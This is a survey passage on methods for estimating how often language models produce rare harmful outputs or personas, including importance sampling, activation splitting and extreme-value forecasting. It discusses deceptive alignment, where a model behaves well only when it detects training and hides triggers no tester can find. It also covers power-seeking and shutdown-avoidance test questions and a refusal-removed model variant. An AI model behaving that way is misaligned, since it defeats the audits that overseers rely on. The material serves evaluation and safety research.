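Suppose the target produces harm of kind A with probability one in a million and kind B with probability one in 100,000. A proposal raises A to half of all outputs but leaves B unchanged. About 99% of runs of 1,000 draws will contain no B. These runs will estimate the total rate of harm at about one in a million, one eleventh of the true rate, even though each contains hundreds of harmful outputs with nearly equal weights. In the remaining 1% of runs, an output of kind B appears with a weight of about one, and the estimate rises to about one in 1,000, roughly 90 times the true rate. The average over all runs is correct, but a researcher who does one run will almost certainly report the low figure.

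Chatterjee and Diaconis use a similar example to show how their check can fail. The target puts about half its probability on one of N points, while the proposal gives all N equal probability. Until that point is sampled, all the weights are the same and the check looks perfect, but the estimate accounts for only about half the probability.

Liu and colleagues measured the effect by changing the definition of the event after sampling. They had tuned the steered proposal for stories above a high toxicity threshold, where its estimate was within 3% of the direct count. When they lowered the threshold and reused the same samples, the estimate for the wider event was 58% too low, because the proposal had concentrated on the most toxic stories and undersampled the milder ones.

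Their own method uses splitting and draws every token from the target model. At intervals, the program copies partial texts that seem to be heading towards the event and divides each text's weight among its copies. For the wider event, its estimates were off by 1% to 14%, depending on how the program grouped the partial texts. The method can still miss a kind of harm by chance, but it does not systematically avoid any kind.

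Combining several proposals, each of which makes a different kind of harm more likely, can reduce the danger. Suppose the program picks one proposal at random before writing each text and uses their combined probability in the weight. If it picks a given proposal 20% of the time, no weight can be more than five times what it would be with that proposal alone. But this only helps with kinds of harm that someone has thought of.

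The smallest published estimates are hard to interpret because the proposal can miss harmful answers. For Phi-4 and a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Angell and colleagues report an estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹². At that rate, direct sampling would need about two trillion answers to find ten harmful ones. Phi-4 may really be that unlikely to comply, or the proposal may have found only harmful answers worded in ways Phi-4 would almost never use and missed the more natural ones that make up most of the true probability. The worst paraphrase of the same request had an estimate of 0.0015, 300 million times higher. Until someone can check such a small estimate, the safest reading is that the rate was too low for direct sampling to detect.

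Importance sampling can in principle reach that far into the tail. Yang and colleagues trained the model's parameters to create a different kind of proposal and tested it on events as rare as one in a billion. Most of these events were the appearance of a particular token somewhere in an output of up to 50 tokens. They could check estimates for such events against a reference value because the model computes the token's probability at every step, so every ordinary output contributes to the reference even if the token never appears. For GPT-2 Small and events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of the estimates from 128 samples were typically within a factor of 15 of the reference. Training each proposal took another 38,400 samples. A reference value for a persona can't be computed this way, because no single token marks its appearance.

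### What a persona in a base model would require

To apply the method to a malicious persona in a base model, a researcher would need a trait vector to steer the proposal, a judge that recognises the persona, and a distribution of prompts. The researcher would sample prompts from that distribution and use the proposal to generate continuations. Only the continuations would need weights, because the prompts already appear with the right frequency. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) applies importance sampling to the prompts instead.

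The evil vectors extracted from OLMo-3 7B vary with the prompt format, so a careful study would combine proposals built from several of them. Yang and colleagues also point out that this kind of steering needs examples of the behaviour, and representative ones are hard to obtain when the behaviour is rare. Researchers can explicitly ask the model to play a villain, but that villain may differ from the one that appears unprompted.

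The judge needs a passage long enough to show consistent traits, but the importance weights are most uneven for long passages. Steering only the opening would help if the persona then persisted without steering.

No published study appears to have used importance sampling to measure harmful personas in a base model. Angell and colleagues used a similar method, but they tested for milder traits in post-trained models. Liu and colleagues studied TinyStories-33M, which has had no assistant training, but they measured the toxicity of its stories rather than the character of a speaker.

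The neutral prompts about Alex would be a sensible place to start, because direct sampling could probably check the steered estimate there. The researcher could then move to prompts on which the persona appears in about one in 10,000 continuations, where a million direct samples would still contain about 100 examples. Both checks would come before the researcher relies on the method for rates too low to check by direct sampling.

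## Estimating how often rare inputs cause a given output

So far, importance sampling has started from one prompt and measured how often the model's random replies are harmful. Under greedy decoding, only the choice of prompt is random. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group, study this case in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They call the general problem low probability estimation: finding the chance that a random input gives an output with some precisely defined property, when that chance is too small for direct sampling. In their experiments the property is that the next token is one particular token t:

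$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\,[\,M(x) = t\,]$$

Here D is the distribution of inputs, and M(x) is the token with the highest logit after the model reads x. A logit is the score a model gives each possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities.

Wu and Hilton used eight input distributions. Within each distribution, all inputs have the same length, between 21 and 34 tokens, and most of the tokens are drawn independently. In one, "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" is followed by random capital letters and punctuation. Others consist of random hexadecimal digits, pieces of Python code or English words in no sensible order. The inputs are mostly gibberish, but their exact probabilities are easy to compute.

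### Triggers that no search finds

Developers usually deal with rare failures by searching for inputs that cause them and then training the model to respond better to those inputs. This doesn't address inputs that the search misses. Wu and Hilton are especially concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a model could look for clues about whether it is in training and behave well only when it is. The clue that triggers the bad behaviour might be one that no tester could produce.

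They distinguish finding a trigger from estimating its probability. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, so importance sampling would return an estimate of zero. But treating the hash as a random function gives an estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷.

The example is favourable because a hash function behaves as if it were random. A trigger learned in training would be part of the model's structure, and an estimator that treated this structure as random could miss the trigger, just as a search would.

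Wu and Hilton suggest testing for deceptive alignment with an input distribution wide enough to give some probability to anything the model might receive in use. The tester would then estimate how often the model does something catastrophic on that distribution. Catastrophe would have to be defined so strictly that the model could never cause one by accident, because otherwise accidents would account for most of the estimate.

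### Two ways to search the inputs

Two of their four methods are forms of importance sampling, with the weights on inputs rather than replies. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling changes the probability of each token at each position:

$$q_i(x_i) \propto p_i(x_i)\, e^{s_i(x_i)/T}$$

Here p_i is the original distribution at position i, and the score s_i(x_i) estimates how much the token x_i raises the target's logit. T controls how strongly the search favours tokens with high scores. The program estimates s_i from gradients, which measure how the logit would respond to a small change in the input. These gradients must be computed on inputs drawn from q, which depends on s, so the program draws a batch of 256 inputs, updates the scores, and repeats this 256 times.

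This method scores each position separately, so it can't represent a case where the target appears only if the last two tokens match. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling can, because it scores the whole input by the target's logit. It takes a random walk through the inputs, changing one token at a time. It uses gradients to propose each change, and an accept-or-reject rule ensures that in the long run the walk visits inputs in the intended proportions.

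Both methods need to come across at least one input that produces the target. If they don't, they return zero.

### Recombining activations

The other two methods need only a sample of ordinary inputs, even if none of them produces the target output. Wu and Hilton call this approach activation extrapolation. Their simple baseline, Gaussian Logit Difference, records how far the target's logit falls short of the highest logit on each input. It treats these shortfalls as roughly normally distributed and estimates how often the shortfall would be zero.

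Quadratic Logit Decomposition uses the model's final activations, from which it computes the logits. The program first rescales them so that all directions have equal variance and no correlation, a step called whitening. It then finds the shortest vector in this space that would make the model output the target, and splits each activation into a part a along that direction and a remainder b. If the parts are independent, the a from one input can go with the b from any other. So n inputs give n² combinations, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the target:

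$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\#\{(i,j) : a^{(i)} + b^{(j)} \text{ produces } t\}$$

With 2¹⁶ (65,536) inputs, there are 2³² (about 4.3 billion) combinations of a and b. The program does not have to try them all, because for each b, the values of a that produce the target form a single interval. After sorting the values of a, it can quickly count how many fall inside that interval.

How much this helps depends on whether both parts contribute to the event. Wu and Hilton work through three cases with independent, normally distributed parts. For an event with probability one in a billion, their formulas imply the following sample sizes.

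| When the target appears | Inputs needed for p = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|
| Only a matters | About 1 billion |
| b matters twice as much as a | About 100,000 |
| Both matter equally | About 32,000 |

Whitening removes correlation, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. Suppose a is large and positive on one input in 1,000 and large and negative on a different one in 1,000, and the same is true of b. The target appears only when both are large and positive. If the parts are independent, this happens on one input in a million. But if they are always large on the same inputs, with independent signs, they are still uncorrelated and the true rate is one in 2,000. Recombination would then give an estimate 500 times too low. With other kinds of dependence, the estimate can be too high. Wu and Hilton found that extra samples improved the method only up to a point, and even then it did worse than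 importance sampling. They attribute this to the independence assumption.

### The test on small models

Wu and Hilton tested the methods on language models with one, two and four layers. To get reference probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² inputs from each distribution. They picked 256 target tokens per distribution with measured rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, although two of the 24 combinations of model and distribution had fewer. Each method could use roughly 2¹⁶ model calls per target. If a target's rate is one in a million, direct sampling with that many calls has only a 6% chance of producing it at all.

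They scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss:

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1$$

where p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate. Ordinary squared error would be useless here, because reporting zero for every target would have an error of at most 10⁻¹⁰. The Itakura–Saito loss depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. It is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters who are unsure of p minimise their expected loss by reporting their honest expectation of it.

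The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions. The last column, a stand-in for direct sampling, gives the loss from reporting one well-chosen constant for every target.

| Layers | Independent tokens | Metropolis–Hastings | Quadratic Logit Decomposition | Gaussian baseline | Best constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.37 | 1.55 | 1.70 | 2.36 | 2.49 |
| 2 | 1.70 | 1.65 | 2.09 | 2.50 | 2.59 |
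| 4 | 1.92 | 1.48 | 2.16 | 2.48 | 2.62 |

The best loss for the four-layer model, 1.48, is what a method would get if every estimate were 11 times too high. The constant's loss of 2.62 corresponds to estimates that are all 36 times too high.

Importance sampling did best on average, but the results varied a lot with the inputs. On the four-layer model, Metropolis–Hastings had a loss of 0.55 on prompts that pair letters with words ("A for American") and end with a letter whose word the model has to give. The independent-token method had a loss of 2.30 on the same prompts, probably because the right answer depends on matching the last letter to an earlier one. On Spanish text, Metropolis–Hastings did worse than both the independent-token method and Quadratic Logit Decomposition.

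These losses make the methods look more accurate than they would be in use. The Itakura–Saito loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, and the methods often returned zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted formula before scoring them. For each target, they chose the formula's parameters using the true probabilities of the other targets, which someone investigating an unfamiliar model would not have.

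### What an underestimate should cost

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a loss that can score a zero without this adjustment. They call it the Shifted-Power Bregman loss:

$$B(p, \hat p) = \int_p^{\hat p} \frac{t-p}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt$$

The integral adds up a penalty at every probability t between the true probability and the estimate. The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α sets how much larger the penalty is for an underestimate than for an overestimate by the same factor. At α = 1.5 the two penalties are equal, apart from a slight effect of ε, and above 1.5 the penalty for an underestimate is larger. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula gives the Itakura–Saito loss. Parulekar and Liu multiply each result by p^(α−2), so that a tenfold error gets about the same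 penalty however rare the target is. They can also give extra weight to the rarest targets.

The next table shows their loss for a target with a true probability of one in ten million, using the values of ε from their main comparison.

| Estimate | Cost at α = 1.5 | Cost at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 |
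| 1,000 times too low | 58 | 989 |
| Zero | About 330 | About 300,000 |

At α = 2, the penalty for an estimate that is 1,000 times too low is more than 160 times the penalty for one that is 1,000 times too high. The penalty for an estimate of zero depends heavily on ε, so it reflects the evaluator's choice of ε as well as the quality of the method.

### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu also introduce an estimator, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting. Splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps and multiplies their probabilities. Here the steps are activations that come closer and closer to producing the target.

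The program starts with 2,000 activations from ordinary inputs and scores each by the target's logit minus the highest other logit. It keeps the top 40%, sets the cut-off at the lowest score kept, and copies the kept activations until there are 2,000 again. Then it moves the copies in many small random steps, rejecting any step that would take a score below the cut-off. It repeats this with higher cut-offs until the score reaches zero, where the model would output the target. At 40% per round, a one-in-a-billion event takes about 23 rounds.

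To determine which activations are plausible during the random steps, Parulekar and Liu fit a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution, in each direction of the whitened space. The estimate is therefore a probability under this fitted distribution rather than under the distribution of real inputs, and some of the activations may not correspond to any possible text. The method still assumes that the directions are independent, but researchers can now inspect and replace the distribution that contains this assumption.

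The choice of distribution can greatly affect accuracy. On 12 targets with hexadecimal inputs, 11 estimates were at least 1,000 times too low under a normal distribution, compared with one under the default Student-t distribution.

Parulekar and Liu reran the earlier benchmark without adjusting the estimates. They also fixed a bug in the published code for Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which improved the method's results. The table gives average losses, which are comparable only within a row.

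| Layers and α | Independent tokens | Metropolis–Hastings | Quadratic Logit Decomposition | Activation-space splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, α = 1.5 | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 layers, α = 1.5 | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 layers, α = 1.5 | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
| 1 layer, α = 2 | 84,000 | 312,000 | 7.9 | 670 |
| 2 layers, α = 2 | 338,000 | 285,000 | 2,000 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers, α = 2 | 538,000 | 279,000 | 860 | 4,500 |

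The two importance-sampling methods, which did best in the original test, rank last here because many of their estimates are zero. The earlier adjustment had replaced each zero with a reasonable small number.

Which of the other two methods ranks higher depends on α. Activation-space splitting is less biased overall, but occasionally gives an estimate that is far too low. Quadratic Logit Decomposition mostly overestimates, and α = 2 penalizes overestimates only lightly. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice should depend on the use. Someone auditing for catastrophic risks may prefer a method that overestimates, while someone with limited time to investigate alarms may prefer the less biased one. Splitting also takes 300 to 400 times as long per target.

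Quadratic Logit Decomposition overestimates the rarest events most, so if post-training made an event rarer, comparing estimates from before and after would probably understate the reduction. The method could therefore be misleading about the effect of training, even though it is safe for an audit.

The differences between the methods are also less certain than they appear in the table. A target with a true rate of 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 2³² inputs, so its reference probability has a relative error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the targets with the fewest appearances, splitting no longer consistently beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition at α = 1.5, but it kept its advantage when they gave extra weight to the rarest remaining targets.

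### Estimates without samples

The Alignment Research Center has since turned to simpler networks, hoping to estimate their behaviour directly from the weights. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates what could be gained with a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ inputs to see it. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability from about a million inputs, or three million in total, and multiply the three estimates.

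The post proposes the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that every kind of network has a "mechanistic" estimator that does at least as well as sampling, if given a short enough explanation of the network's structure. The Center has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but roughly it means that the estimate can't rest on the assumption that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. If a network outputs 1 on a hundred tested inputs, sampling gives the estimate that it usually outputs 1. A mechanistic estimate would have to justify that from the network's structure.

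The clearest success so far is for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. Its algorithm estimates a particular network's average output over normally distributed inputs without running the network on any of them. The algorithm tracks the mean and covariance of the activations from layer to layer, plus higher-order statistics called cumulants, which measure how far the activations depart from a normal distribution. These departures are small in a wide random network, so a few orders of cumulants are enough.

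They proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a required error of ε, a version of the algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², where n is the width of the network. Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². The proof covers polynomial activation functions and errors no larger than about 1/n, and the guarantee holds on average over random weights. In experiments with the more common ReLU activation function and a width of 256, the best versions needed about 1,000 times less computation than sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The algorithms often take longer to run than sampling because the researchers did not optimise the code.

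The test most relevant to rare events replaced the last activation function with a threshold, so that the average output became a small probability. With as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, the algorithm had a relative error below 30% for events with a probability of about one in 570,000. Direct sampling with the same computation would have about a 1% chance of producing even one such event.

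Training breaks the assumption these estimates depend on. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), specific higher-order departures from a normal distribution can become much more important in a trained network, so the algorithm would need some form of advice about which ones to track. The Center reported partial progress in 2025 on a network with a single hidden layer in which only the second layer of weights is trained. Its other recent results, in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026), concern random mathematical problems with no learned parameters.

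Applying this to language models is much further away. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by one of its researchers, lists several missing ingredients, including ways to identify structure during training, handle real-world inputs, and define good behaviour mathematically. On the first, the researcher writes that the group doesn't have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand". 4o4-ai's *AlgZoo*, a summary of another of the group's projects, reports that the largest trained model the team believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, compared with about seven billion in OLMo-3 7B.

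### From one token to a persona

These methods require a formal definition, which a persona lacks, but a judge model could supply one. Wu and Hilton suggest this for buggy code, where the event is GPT-4 ending its answer with "YES" when asked whether the model's output contains a bug. A researcher could similarly define a malicious persona as a passage that a fixed judge model labels malicious. The estimator would then have to handle the judge as well as the model being studied, and even a perfect estimate would include passages the judge wrongly labels malicious.

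Random sampling of the reply is less of an obstacle in principle, because the reply is again fully determined if the random numbers used to sample it count as part of the input. Real prompts are also manageable. According to *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton's two activation methods would work with any input distribution, because they only need samples from it.

The length of the output is a bigger problem. Quadratic Logit Decomposition and activation-space splitting both use one set of final activations, which directly produces the next token. But a persona appears over perhaps hundreds of tokens, and each token changes the activations that produce the next, so no single set of final activations determines whether the whole passage will be malicious.

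The presumption of independence is also badly suited to personas, because one speaker's remarks depend on one another. Suppose one reply in 1,000 begins with a malicious remark. If each of the first five remarks independently had that same chance of being malicious, all five would be malicious in one reply out of 10¹⁵. But if half of the malicious openings come from a speaker who stays malicious throughout, the true rate is about one in 2,000. An estimator that didn't represent the speaker would underestimate the rate by a factor of 500 billion.

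It seems feasible to use these methods for the narrower task of estimating how often ordinary prompts push a base model's activations unusually far along an evil persona vector at the end of the prompt. This event depends on one set of activations, and splitting could use the distance along the vector as its score. Quadratic Logit Decomposition would gain nothing if it used the vector's direction for one of its two parts, because the event would then depend on that part alone.

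The result would describe the model's internal state, and a high value could mean only that the prompt is about a villain. To relate the result to behaviour, the researcher would need to sample continuations of prompts with increasingly high values and count how many contain a malicious speaker. The researcher would also need to check the fitted distribution against direct counts at thresholds that ordinary prompts cross fairly often, because the hexadecimal test showed that a wrong assumption about the tail can badly distort the estimate.

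## Extrapolating from common failures to rare ones

If an event is too rare to observe, a researcher can measure how its probability changes across cases where it is more common, and then extend the trend. The cases can be many prompts given to one model, or one prompt given to a series of models that misbehave less and less often. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) lists such forecasts among the methods for events too rare to measure by directly simulating deployment. Extrapolation can save many samples, but the estimate depends on the trend continuing beyond the measured cases.

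### From a thousand prompts to a hundred thousand

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, try to predict the worst a model will do on a large set of prompts by testing it on a much smaller set. Both sets come from the same distribution, so they differ only in size.

Jones and colleagues measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled reply shows the behaviour being tested, instead of drawing one reply per prompt and recording a yes or a no. Two prompts with probabilities of one in a million and one in a hundred would probably both pass a one-reply test, but the difference between them helps show how quickly the risk rises towards the riskiest prompts.

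They then convert each probability into a score:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

The score rises with p and has no upper or lower limit, so a trend line in the score can be extended indefinitely without implying a probability above 1.

The shape of the line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws follows one of three families of distributions, after rescaling. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores belong with the Gumbel family, for which the chance of exceeding a high score falls exponentially as the score rises. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, then for high scores

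$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

where a is negative. Their reason for choosing this family is an analogy with pretraining, where the logarithm of the loss falls roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of computation grows. Drawing more prompts and keeping the riskiest is also a kind of optimisation, so they expect a similar line. This is more of a motivation than a proof.

They fit a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. With 1,000 prompts, those ten run from about the top 1 in 100 to the top 1 in 1,000. Now let Q(n) be the score that one prompt in n exceeds. By definition S(Q(n)) is 1/n, so

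$$-\log n = aQ(n) + b, \qquad Q(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

The forecast for the riskiest of n prompts is the probability with this score, exp(−e^(−Q(n))).

Suppose the top 1 in 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the top 1 in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. A straight line in the score means that every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent by the same factor. Here it shrinks from 6 to 4, or by a third. It then shrinks to 2.67 for the top 1 in 10,000 and to 1.78 for the top 1 in 100,000, and 10^(−1.78) is about 1.7%. (The paper prints the last formula with −b in place of +b. That must be a slip, since it contradicts the line above it, and in this example it would give a forecast of 99.6%.)

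The table repeats the calculation with other values for the top 1 in 1,000, keeping the top 1 in 100 at one in a million.

| Measured for the top 1 in 1,000 | Forecast for the top 1 in 10,000 | Forecast for the top 1 in 100,000 | Forecast for the top 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.007% | 0.03% | 0.13% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 1.7% | 6.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 18% | 42% |

A tenfold error in one measured probability can raise the forecast for 100,000 prompts by a factor of ten or lower it by a factor of 50. Using ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts depend on which prompts happen to be in the test.

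Many low-risk prompts can together matter more than the riskiest one. If a million prompts each have an elicitation probability of one in a million, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63%. Jones and colleagues therefore also use the line to forecast this overall chance, as well as the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

### How accurate the forecasts were

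The main test used 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, a version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts that might draw out the answer. Jones and colleagues then computed the probability that the model under test would give one specific short answer. This takes a single run of the model and no sampling, so it works for probabilities of any size. But it leaves out every other wording of the same answer, so it understates the chance of a harmful reply.

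The paper compares its forecasts with those of a simpler method, called log-normal, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores. Of the paper's forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were. The paper's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

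The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some misses were very large. Even if the 72% of forecasts that fell within a factor of ten had all been off by the full factor of ten, the other 28% would have been off by an average of 3.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 3,000.

Forecasting the share of prompts above a threshold worked better. Jones and colleagues made these forecasts only when the true share was so small that a test would contain less than one such prompt on average. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of six or seven, compared with a factor of thousands for the log-normal fit. A normal distribution fitted to all the scores mostly reflects ordinary prompts, and a small error in how quickly its tail thins out becomes very large far from the centre.

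A smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku was closer to real use. Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 full replies to each of 10,000 prompts per question and looked for a keyword anywhere in the reply. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with a factor of three for simply reporting the highest probability in the test. When no test prompt had a probability above 50% but a later prompt did, the forecast predicted this in 75% of cases. However, the forecasts extrapolated at most a hundredfold, and the behaviours were common enough to find by sampling.

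The experiment most relevant to personas used 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that tell an assistant what role to play. The prompts covered 21 fields, such as sales and medicine, and 15 tones, such as patient or authoritative. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then answered two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. In one question, a government agency offers a choice between analysing its existing policies and creating new ones, and choosing to create new ones counts as seeking power.

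For single questions, the forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, highlights this result. But the gap narrowed, with errors of 0.14 and 0.18, when no system prompt in the test had made the bad answer the more likely one, which is when a developer would most need a forecast.

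The difference in error between the Gumbel line and the log-normal fit shrank further when Jones and colleagues combined ten questions about the same trait into one score. This comes closer to measuring a persona, since a persona is consistent across questions. The errors were then about 0.07 for the Gumbel line and 0.06 for the log-normal fit, though the Gumbel line still underestimated much less often. Jones and colleagues also caution that answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what a model does in open-ended conversations.

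Two of the four models in the main test were the base versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku. Jones and colleagues pool the results for all four, so there is no published comparison between the base models and their post-trained versions. Separate values of a and b for each version would have shown whether post-training changed how quickly risk rises towards the riskiest prompts (a change in a) or only shifted the high scores up or down together (a change in b alone).

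### Which way the forecast errs

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, derive where the errors come from. For a test of M prompts and a deployment of N, they split the difference between the forecast and the true highest score into three main parts:

$$\text{forecast} - \text{truth} \approx T + C - G$$

The method has to estimate how rare each of the top scores is, and these estimates are noisy. It treats the highest score among 1,000 prompts as the top 1 in 1,001, but that score could easily be the top 1 in 300 or the top 1 in 5,000. On a logarithmic scale, the top scores are on average a little rarer than the method assumes, and the gap is largest for the highest score. This makes the fitted line too steep, so a forecast from a line fitted to ten points tends to be too high.

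This bias exists even if the true tail is perfectly straight. In that case, the one-in-N score rises by a fixed amount each time the number of prompts grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). Schwarzer and Niekum calculate that when the deployment is 100 times larger than the test, the average forecast exceeds the true score by 2.1 times that amount. In the worked example, that would turn a true value of 1.7% into a forecast of about 6%. Jones and colleagues also found that their forecasts were slightly too high, and that the gap grew the further they extrapolated.

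C depends on the curvature of the tail. The forecast is too low if the highest scores thin out more slowly than a Gumbel tail, and too high if they thin out faster. G is zero unless the test misses a rare kind of prompt that appears in deployment. In that case the line describes only the common prompts, and G is how far the worst rare prompt's score exceeds the worst common prompt's.

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, an earlier version of the paper, emphasises that the method typically errs on the safe side by overestimating risk. The current version gives more weight to underestimates, partly because of a new test on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and scored each by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models,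 which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. At the deployment size where each model's forecast did worst, the typical forecast was too low by a factor of between 5 and 246, depending on the model.

Those forecasts used only 44 test prompts, so the ten highest scores made up nearly a quarter of the test and could hardly represent the extreme tail. In a related experiment with a similar score and the smallest Qwen3 model, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts but slightly too high with 5,000. For some other scores, such as the length of the reply, the average forecast was too high, probably because the score has an upper limit that the line doesn't account for. A developer therefore can't assume that forecasts for a new behaviour will err in the safe direction.

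Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In one experiment, a small model had to keep secret a password given in its instructions. Fine-tuning cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 and also made the worst leaks far less likely. When they tried the same method on WildChat, most of the model's replies became strings of asterisks. A gentler version left ordinary replies intact and cut the squared error by a factor of about three. Neither version helps measure how common a persona is in an existing model, because the training changes how common it is.

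### A rare persona as a missed cluster

Anthropic's summary compares the forecast to predicting the temperature deep in a lake from readings at a few shallow depths. The comparison also shows how the method can fail. In summer, many lakes have a warm upper layer and much colder water below, with a sharp temperature drop between them. Readings from the upper layer are almost no help in predicting that drop.

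Prompts that bring out a rare persona could be separated from ordinary prompts in a similar way. Suppose one prompt in 20,000 is a villain's scene in which the model has a 30% chance of giving a harmful reply, and all other prompts follow the line in the worked example. A test on 1,000 prompts has a 95% chance of containing no such scene. In that case, ignoring noise and the upward bias, the forecast maximum for 100,000 prompts would be 1.7%. But those prompts would contain about five villain scenes, so the true maximum would be 30%.

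More test prompts help only when there are enough to include the scenes. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of missing them all is 61%, and reducing it to 5% takes about 60,000. A test that contains exactly one scene may also mislead, because one outlier among the ten highest scores changes the slope of the line.

The mixture of personas gives some reason to expect such a gap. Each sentence of evidence multiplies a persona's odds, so a prompt with 20 sentences of cruel speech can make a cruel persona thousands of times more likely than a prompt with 10. If users mostly write either ordinary questions or full scenes, few prompts will fall in between. A persona that appears only after a particular phrase is even harder to forecast. As Schwarzer and Niekum point out, no forecast based only on common prompts can succeed when a model's behaviour on them gives hardly any hint of its behaviour on rare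 ones.

However, real prompts may fill the gap between ordinary requests and villain scenes. People also write angry letters, stories with mildly unpleasant narrators, and dialogue for morally doubtful characters. If there are enough of these, the scores could rise smoothly across the range, and a test might detect the trend.

But a smooth tail doesn't have to be a Gumbel tail. In the mixture, evidence adds to a persona's log odds, so it would be just as natural for the log odds to rise by a constant amount with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. With the same two measurements as before, the top 1 in 10,000 prompts would then have a probability of about 1%, and the top 1 in 100,000 would have 50% instead of 1.7%. All ten points lie between the top 1 in 100 and the top 1 in 1,000, where the two curves never differ by more than about a quarter, so we couldn't tell them apart with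 such noisy data.

Each prompt's elicitation probability is also hard to measure in practice. A persona has no fixed wording whose probability a researcher could compute, and if the probability is one in 10,000, 100 sampled replies per prompt will usually show nothing. In their sampling experiment, Jones and colleagues drew 500 replies per prompt for questions where fewer than ten prompts had produced the behaviour at all. They suggest importance sampling as a more efficient way to measure small probabilities. Angell and colleagues have since done this for thousands of wordings, although their forecasts for unseen prompts stayed within the range of the sample.

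### From a less safe model to the target

Pernice and Aranguri keep the prompt fixed and change the model. They point out that the trend Jones and colleagues found may reflect how harmful the prompts in a collection are more than how the model's replies to any one prompt are distributed, so they consider the two methods complementary. Their method, Logit Path Extrapolation, needs a second version of the target model that misbehaves more often. For Qwen 3 4B, they used an existing version with the activation direction associated with refusing removed.

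At each token, the program runs both models on the text so far and blends their logits:

$$\ell_\alpha = \alpha\,\ell_{\text{target}} + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{variant}}$$

The program samples from the less safe variant when α is 0 and from the target when α is 1. Values in between give a series of models that comply with harmful requests less often as α rises. Pernice and Aranguri found that the logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly linearly with α, except where compliance is close to certain. They measure the rate at values of α where it is easy to observe, fit a line, and extend it to α = 1.

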